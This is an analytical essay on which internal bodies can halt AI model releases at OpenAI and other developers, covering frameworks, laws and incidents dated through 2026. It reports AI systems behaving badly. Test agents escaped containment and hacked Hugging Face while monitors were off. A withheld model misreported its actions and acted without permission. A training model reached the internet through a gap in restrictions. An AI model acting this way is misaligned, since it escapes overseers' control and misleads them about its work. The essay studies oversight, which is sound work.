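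The failures had different causes. Boeing's employees who had the knowledge lacked career protection. The regulator at Davis-Besse was formally independent but did not have the facts. Moving a review body within an organisation fixes its reporting line, which is the easiest part to change. SUBSAFE's advantage is that it also pays for engineers who understand the work, requires evidence that others can check, and audits the auditors' own headquarters. Even so, it had become complacent by the 1980s, when the Navy had gone more than 15 years without losing a submarine.

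## Who can stop a release at the main AI developers

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company, first reviews a model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether to release it. Only the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, has a formal veto, so it can halt a release after that decision.

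### OpenAI's advisory group

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the steps before Altman's decision. Before deploying a model the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests on it, and staff send the results to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or asks for a closer investigation, such as a laboratory study by outsiders. A separate Safeguards Report describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the remaining risk. If the group finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose stronger ones or a narrower release.

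The framework doesn't name the team that writes these reports or require it to be independent of the people building the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

The person the group advises also chooses its members. Altman or his designate appoints them for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. If most members doubted Heron's filter and the chair did not, the group could still recommend the launch. A member who often opposes launches might not be reappointed.

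OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot hold up a release by asking for more data, which OpenAI calls a "filibuster". If the group asked for a new test of Heron's filter, Altman could launch without waiting for the result. The group can withhold its recommendation because the evidence is weak, but that does not stop the release.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related complaint that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI sets no level of assurance for its safeguards. The group would find it hard to prove that leadership had ignored such a loose standard. The commentary does consider the framework clearer than the previous version, and welcomes its attention to models that might misbehave inside the company.

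OpenAI staff would probably hear if leadership overrode the group's advice, because any employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major deployments, but it does not promise to tell the public when leadership has rejected the group's advice. Outsiders may therefore learn of a disagreement only from a leak or a lawsuit.

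OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model that the company plans to release, and to agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what AI can do. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. Significant changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can also require a new review, and the advisory group decides when it is unclear whether one is needed. This makes it harder for a product team to avoid review by calling a release minor, provided someone brings the case to the group.

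### The agreements with two attorneys general

The committee's power to halt a release comes from OpenAI's restructuring. Until October 2025, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business through a limited liability company. OpenAI then converted that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, allowed the change after OpenAI made commitments to them. California recorded the commitments in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware in a statement of no objection.

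Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy project whose authors work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and for Encode AI, goes through the agreements clause by clause. Several clauses affect who can stop a release:

- The Safety and Security Committee oversees how the corporation develops and deploys models. It can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release.
- On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
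- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the corporation's board meetings.
- The corporation must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- The Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.

Under the clause about the mission, the directors would no longer count revenue from Heron as a benefit of releasing it, although they could still count its benefits to users. In practice, it is hard to tell which consideration influenced a director, particularly one who believes that OpenAI needs revenue to pursue its mission.

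#### Approving a release or halting it

According to Not For Private Gain, the committee also has a contractual right of approval over the corporation's safety and security actions. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt if the committee can't meet before a planned release, because the model then stays unreleased instead of going out by default.

OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which releases need approval or how the company defines a safety and security action. The Preparedness Framework doesn't answer these questions, because OpenAI wrote it six months before the restructuring. It lets the committee review leadership's decisions and the board reverse them, but it doesn't describe a required approval. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, reports that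 the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays and sometimes asked for more data "prior to final review". His wording suggests that at least some models go to the committee before release.

No published rule requires the committee to show that a model is dangerous before halting it, so the committee could refuse a release because the evidence of safety is weak. It has not published a standard for how strong that evidence must be. It oversees development as well as deployment, so it may also be able to stop internal use.

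Altman cannot override the committee under the agreements as Not For Private Gain describes them. The full Foundation board might be able to, since the committee is part of it. A board resolution sets out the committee's authority, but OpenAI has not published it. If the board dissolved the committee or ignored its decision, it would risk a dispute with two attorneys general, who meet OpenAI's leaders regularly. California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

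British nuclear safety committees have a similar arrangement, but the nuclear regulator sees their records and employs specialists who can judge them. The public cannot see what the attorneys general learn from their meetings, and *Not For Private Gain* lists no duty to notify them when the corporation and the committee disagree.

### Members, staff and overlapping boards

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. The Foundation's account is more likely to be right. The difference matters because the agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, who sits only on the Foundation's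 board. Christiano appears to meet that requirement.

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and evaluated frontier models for the US government. He keeps his government post but will not take part there in model evaluations or anything concerning OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He adds that he is not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

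When OpenAI (2024) created the committee, Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, who was helping to review projects that he ran. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June 2024, and Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later. The announcement of Christiano's appointment does not list the other members. According to Not For Private Gain, all the members were part-time directors by September 2026, so Altman was no longer a member.

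The committee now has a separate reporting line and at least two members who can question technical evidence, but its resources look weaker. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the corporation, although it has hired people to make grants. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation does the safety work.

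The corporation may be lending staff to the committee under a support agreement that OpenAI has not published. That would give the committee more capacity, but those employees would presumably return to jobs at the company whose models they had criticised. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme in a similar way before the Columbia accident.

The Foundation's and the corporation's boards also overlap heavily. Before Christiano's appointment, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't sit on both. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. If the committee halted a valuable release and the dispute went to the full Foundation board, most of the directors hearing it would also be responsible for the corporation's business. The agreements require directors who sit on both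 boards to take annual training on their separate duties to each, which is a modest protection against a conflict that large.

OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale. Its authors have campaigned over the restructuring and call it "a major loss for the public", so they are likely to interpret missing information unfavourably. But OpenAI could settle many of their complaints by publishing the relevant documents.

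### Two frameworks at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet California's law and the European code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The two policies differ in ways that affect a review body.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
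|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, a wider range of weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Internal use | Covers powerful internal agents | Mostly covers external deployment, with some internal risks from models that evade oversight |
| Most dangerous capabilities | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI withholds a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
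| Advisory group | Judges capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation | Gives recommendations that inform the written case for accepting the risk |
| Outside experts | Test models when OpenAI decides it needs deeper testing and finds it feasible | "May" contribute |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer policy a "watered-down version" of the older one. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer policy, but the promise to halt development appears only in the older one. This is the main reason to worry, because it lets OpenAI weaken or ignore some of its strongest commitments at less legal risk. The newer policy refers to the older one for details of how OpenAI governs deployment, but this reference may not make those details enforceable.

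The criticism goes too far in places. The newer policy covers more kinds of risk and smaller disasters. The two policies also differ less on outside testing than they seem to, because even under the older one OpenAI decides when a model needs it.

The older policy also doesn't specify what safeguards a model with Critical capability would need. OpenAI had not worked them out when it published the framework, but said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had not updated the framework by then and was improvising. A committee judging Astra's safeguards had no published standard to apply, and OpenAI was both writing the standard and asking for approval.

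OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In late September, it moved closer to requiring evidence before a model can advance, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

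By November OpenAI had built part of this into a computer system called Control Room, which gives each research job an identity number and checks whether the job may continue whenever it requests output from a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which models act as agents must have an approved safety case. OpenAI can cut off a job within 35 seconds of deciding to stop it, and if Control Room fails, no job gets any output. The safety case requirement resembles SUBSAFE's treatment of missing records. How much it improves the evidence depends on who approves the safety cases and how often they reject them.

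Under OpenAI's newest statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model now needs a safety review before employees can use it outside research, and another before public release. This closes much of the gap around internal deployment. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. This leaves open who carries out a review when neither body takes part, and whether that person can refuse approval.

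### Anthropic

Anthropic has given more formal authority to a single safety officer. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to deploy it. Before deploying it, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors, but the policy gave them no power to stop a particular release.

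Giving the decision to both the chief executive and the officer suggests that the officer could block a release by disagreeing. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, is also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, which could affect how freely he would object. The chief executive would find him harder to ignore than an ordinary employee, but Kaplan has more to gain from the company's success than an outside reviewer would.

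Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, inconclusive evidence about a model's capabilities did not by itself block a release. Anthropic could add safeguards and release the model, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular Risk Reports and public plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy therefore gives an officer who objects to weak safeguards less support when a rival is close behind, which is also when the pressure to launch is likely to be greatest.

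### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers published shorter accounts of their decisions in frameworks dating from 2025.

| Developer | Who decides on deployment | What the decision turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate corporate governance body" | Whether the safety case is adequate for each danger threshold the model has reached |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates, after staff make a recommendation | Whether safeguards have brought the risk down to medium or low, and whether the benefits outweigh what remains |
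| Meta | A leadership team, after reviewers assess the remaining risk | Whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards |
| xAI | No named committee, though xAI assigns owners to particular risks | Limits on test results, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests |

Google DeepMind's rule is the clearest in requiring that a model be shown to be safe. If the governance body finds the safety case inadequate, the model should not go on general release, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. However, Google chooses which body reviews the safety case, and the rule applies only after a model reaches a threshold, so a model might never need a safety case if a weak test misses a dangerous ability.

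At Microsoft and Meta, reviewers advise the executives who decide whether to launch a model. The executives can refuse a launch for lack of evidence, but the reviewers cannot veto a launch the executives want. xAI's numerical limits are easier for outsiders to check than a judgement that risk is acceptable, but they provide little information about who would stop a launch if a model failed, or who could change the limits soon after the failure.

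### How outsiders have rated the frameworks

Companies get credit in ratings of these documents mostly for describing a process. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability as a feature that developers' policies share, and defines it as an intention to set up internal and external oversight. A company can meet that definition without giving anyone the power to refuse a release.

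*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is stricter, scoring twelve developers' frameworks between 8% and 35% in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, gave its highest grade, C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. The index covers companies' wider conduct as well as their policies.

Both ratings predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's second framework, so they don't show which company has the stronger rules now. Each also combines many criteria into one score, so a developer could gain more points by describing its tests in detail than it would lose by letting the chief executive ignore the results.

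### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their reviews and the internal governance behind them. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law does not require any internal body to have a veto, so a company could comply by explaining that its chief executive reads the assessment and decides alone.

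The law can make a veto more durable if a company chooses to create one. A developer whose framework requires a committee to approve each release would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it launched a model without that approval. However, the penalty is small compared with the revenue from a successful model, and it gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the commitment vague.

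The European code goes further on the decision whether to proceed with a model. Signatories agree to do so only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty. They also agree to give the people responsible for managing those risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. These commitments come close to requiring a company to hold back a model that has not been shown to be safe, but the company decides whether the risks are acceptable and chooses who makes that decision. At OpenAI, the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for European purposes. The code does not require that they or any other internal body hold a veto. It is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

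New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It places duties on the developer but does not give an internal reviewer the power to block a release.

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord on what it calls super intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The board committee could be a suitable body to hold a veto over releases, but the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a chief executive who overrode the committee would not be breaking the law.

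OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, the four firms can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The firms cannot stop a release themselves, but they could give the Safety and Security Committee independent evidence that it may not have the staff to gather.

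Of these laws and agreements, only OpenAI's restructuring agreements give an internal body the power to halt a release, and they bind no other developer. Their value depends partly on whether the attorneys general are willing to act. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the same week OpenAI announced the outside assessments. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI now has more reason to take his office seriously, but a lawsuit after an incident is a slower check than a committee that can refuse a release beforehand.

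## What the AI review bodies have done, and whether the evidence changed

The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has testified that the committee formally asked for delays to two releases. Few other decisions by AI review bodies are public. In one of the earliest known cases, people used a model before the review body had seen it.

### The Deployment Safety Board

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review major new models before the public used them, but it had not reviewed this one. Microsoft first told the New York Times in 2024 that the test had not involved an OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

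The board came up again in 2026 in Musk v. Altman, the trial in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the model had not presented a huge risk, but that OpenAI still needed "to set strong precedents" while the stakes were low, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

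The facts about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, are in dispute. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about its launch and had wrongly cited the company's legal department. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Molo put this to an expert on nonprofit boards, who said that a board could not accept such conduct. The expert's answer assumed that Molo's account was true, so it isn't evidence for that account. The jury found that Musk had sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports this as a win for OpenAI, but the verdict did not establish what happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

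In both cases the argument was about whether the model had to go to the board. The threat of refusal can improve a file only if someone has to submit it. The Indian test also shows how a business partner can get around a review body, since it was Microsoft that put the model in front of users.

### Kolter's testimony

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the same trial on 12 May 2026. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models "many other times" by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, also reported the two formal requests.

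This is the most direct evidence that a review body at an AI developer has held up releases by asking for evidence. But Kolter did not say which models were involved, how long they waited, what data the committee wanted or how OpenAI's staff responded. Staff may have run new experiments or only submitted existing data. Either would have delayed a model, so the delays don't show that the committee's requests produced new evidence.

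It is also unclear how much power the committee was using. Kolter spoke of requesting a delay, which suggests that the company agreed to wait when he asked. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's leaders accept the committee's authority, or that the delays caused them little trouble. The requests may even predate the agreements with the attorneys general, because OpenAI had said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

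If the incentive argument is right, product teams will prepare better files before the committee sees them. Kolter instead described a committee that often found files incomplete and asked for more data. Like the FDA's letters to drug companies, this is evidence of correction after submission. If the threat of delay were also changing how teams prepare, the committee should ask for the same kind of data less often over time. A log of its requests would show any decline, although a decline could also mean that members had grown tired of asking.

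Kolter was under oath, but his testimony suited OpenAI, which was defending itself against the charge that its nonprofit no longer mattered. He said that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. A few part-time directors can't check much of what 200 people produce, so the committee's questions may reflect what caught its members' attention more than the overall quality of the files.

### An open-weight model in 2025

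In July 2025, a week before OpenAI was due to publish the weights of a new model, Altman himself announced an indefinite delay for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI had already postponed the release by a month. Altman pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were out.

OpenAI published the model that August, along with the results of an unusually demanding test. Its researchers had trained a version to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks, to find out what a malicious user might achieve with the weights. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. This is much stronger evidence than a test of the ordinary model would have been, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them.

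The researchers may have planned or begun the test before the delay, so the timing doesn't show that the delay led to it. Altman named no review body in his announcement. The head of the model team gave a broader reason for waiting, saying that OpenAI wanted to be proud of the model in every respect. The delay could be one of the two that Kolter mentioned, but he said nothing that identifies it.

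### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released the models that the agents ran on, so a veto limited to public releases would not have covered the test.

Not For Private Gain lists several points at which OpenAI could have stopped earlier. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and by then Hugging Face had made it public.

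The advice of 27 June may only have meant that no rule required the evaluation to stop. But it also suggests that the evaluation would continue unless someone gave a reason to end it. If the burden of proof had been on the team running the test, staff would have had to explain the suspicious activity before continuing.

Nobody has said publicly whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about these warnings. If it did not, OpenAI needs rules about which incidents its staff must report to the committee, and a stronger veto would not help. If it did hear and let the tests continue, its members misjudged the risk or were unwilling to act. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation, which is awkward if the investigation has to cover the committee's own role.

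### The August pauses and Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. On 18 August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

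That has at least the form of a refusal for lack of evidence, since OpenAI did not claim that the run would be dangerous. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said that people could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as speaking for the company. None of these accounts describes a review body refusing the run over the objections of the people who wanted it. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

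Under one new rule, when a monitor indicates that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, safety and security staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which reverses the advice of 27 June. The rule applies to training and tests, which a committee that meets occasionally could not supervise hour by hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

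After its August warning, OpenAI gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations, and on 1 September it designated Astra as Critical. The extra tests could establish what Astra was able to do, but not whether its safeguards were adequate, because the framework still specified no safeguards for that level. Not For Private Gain does credit OpenAI with applying the framework when it paused some of the work on Astra.

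### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. On 28 September it announced it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

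According to The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more often dishonest about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off with what OpenAI calls laziness, a model's tendency to give up when it runs into difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on that.

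OpenAI had run the tests and the results were bad, so this was closer to a refusal over danger than to one over a lack of evidence. OpenAI hopes to train new versions from the same base model.

No report names the body that made the decision. The advisory group, Altman or the committee could have made the final decision, or the product team may have withdrawn the model itself. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and Jain made the public statement. On television the next day, Altman called the decision normal business, saying the model would not have been good for users. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that outsiders need a way to determine how companies make such choices.

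OpenAI also gave up relatively little by holding this model back. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old and behaved better in these tests, so the only benefit of a release was the new model's improvement over Astra. When the benefit is that small, the break-even formula justifies refusal even at a low probability of harm. The decision therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that behaved just as badly but was much more useful than its predecessor. The decision also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time when several of them were publicly calling for the industry to slow down.

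OpenAI explained the decision largely by comparing the model with its predecessor. Such a comparison does not guard against the gradual loosening seen at NASA unless OpenAI also has a fixed standard. Jain's phrase "the bar" suggests that it has one, but the public does not know what that standard is. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, said the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

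OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in the same month, for a separate reason. On 20 September, a model in training had gotten limited access to the internet through a gap in the company's restrictions. GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models involved.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

On the day it withheld the model, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. They address several weaknesses that outside reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case. According to thezvi's summary, staff should check whether a model recognises or games its evaluations, run worst-case stress tests, and compare present tests with past failures. They should also record dissents in a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine a project has failed and explain why.

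The guidelines list the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist as approvers. If all three have to sign, each has something close to a veto over training. But all three are senior managers at OpenAI, and the research lead will probably want the run to go ahead. The newsletter suggests adding the board and members of the technical staff, so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management. It also expresses doubt that the full list would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

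On 18 November, OpenAI described its safety reviews between stages and presented safety cases as something it had introduced. It says it demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that this slows its releases.

OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This could just be loose drafting in a post written for the public, but the wording matters for the incentive argument because a team that can choose whether the group reviews its determinations has less to fear from the group.

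### Anthropic's holds and METR's reviews

Anthropic has held back models too. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research until March 2023, when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. In April 2026 it gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. Neither model was held back because a review body found the file on it too weak. These decisions show that a company's leaders may hold back a model for reasons that its formal process doesn't cover, so counting every withheld model as a veto would overstate the effect of vetoes.

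METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to testing the evidence. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion, though not with all the reasoning.

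Readers of the pilot learn that Anthropic thinks the risk is low and which steps of its argument a knowledgeable outsider doubts. METR had no power to stop a release, and Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report, had been on sale since May. So a developer can commission and publish criticism of its own safety argument even when the reviewer has no veto. The threat of bad publicity may have put some of the same pressure on Anthropic as a veto would, since it had invited a reviewer who might disagree in public. But Anthropic chose to run the pilot, and a company that volunteers for criticism is probably more confident in its evidence than one that doesn't.

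### What changed in the evidence

OpenAI's rules for evidence were already changing before the incidents of 2026. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised clearer guidance on how OpenAI evaluates and discloses its safeguards, and added a written report on safeguards to the existing one on capabilities. Around the same time, OpenAI had reportedly made its safety reviews much shorter than they were for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader at OpenAI, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". The Safety and Security Committee could already delay releases by then, but that did not stop reviews from getting shorter. Time is only a crude measure of a review, though, because an automated test can do in an hour what used to take a person a week.

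The table compares what OpenAI said it did or required before the summer of 2026 with what it has said since.

| | Before summer 2026 | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Automated tests, with deeper reviews in support, mainly before deployment | Tests of alignment during training as well, and constant attempts to break out of the company's own containment |
| Elicitation | Any round of testing is a lower bound; one open-weight model retrained to be as dangerous as possible | Worst-case stress tests, and checks for models that recognise or game an evaluation |
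| Outside checks | Third parties test some models to confirm or add to OpenAI's claims | Four outside organisations work with internal models, training data and staff |
| Stated doubts | Staff describe the remaining risk in a report on safeguards | Guidelines also ask for written dissents and a complete account of the remaining risk |

Every row suggests better evidence, but the rows mostly describe what staff are supposed to do. If a rule requires staff to record dissents, for example, they can all write "none" on the form. Finding out whether the evidence improved would require reading the files for comparable models from before and after the changes.

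The outside checks are the easiest change to examine because the assessors have published some of their terms. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described third-party tests as a way to confirm claims and protect against blind spots. A year later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, with procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

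Apollo is sending six people for four months, as reported by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If they work full time, that is 24 person-months, six times what the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had. Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations do not bring out such behaviour.
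- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is a better design than asking an evaluator to run a few tests on a finished model. If the fourth claim is false, for instance, detecting no attempts in internal use is only weak support for the third. Apollo will also report the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

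The access is narrower than the "employee-level" access Altman promised in September, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest. METR's assessment will be less extensive than one it proposed in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the assessors' own announcements describe these limits. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote.

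Even the narrower access is better than what outside researchers had when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. Three of them had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Other explanations

The dates make it hard to credit the committee's veto with most of these changes. The agreements that secured its power date from October 2025. Nine months later, OpenAI was still running dangerous evaluations without its usual monitors. It announced the new rules for training within a month of disclosing the Hugging Face incident.

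Nearly every public change has a more immediate cause than the veto. OpenAI wrote its governance framework of May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and European rules. The August changes came after the incident and the first warning about Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI did not consider them solely a response to the breach, and described a wider tightening as its models grow more capable. In November, however, OpenAI said its stronger safeguards dated from the incident, and it tied the outside assessments to the White House accord. It was also under legal pressure. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, and California's suit cited 80 incidents, according to ITPro.

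Stronger models also need more evidence, with or without a review body. A developer can dismiss the risk of a weak model in a paragraph, because the model plainly can't do much harm. Astra's developer had to show that its safeguards would hold, which takes more tests and more pages. Astra's file would therefore be a large improvement on GPT-4's even if no committee had existed.

The veto may still have contributed in ways that outsiders can't see. The committee could have insisted on the August pauses in private, or staff could have learned what to prepare from its earlier requests for data. An incident can also make an existing veto more effective, since managers who have just been embarrassed are less likely to override a refusal. In that case the improvement depends on the incident and the veto together, and there is no clear way to say how much of it is due to each.

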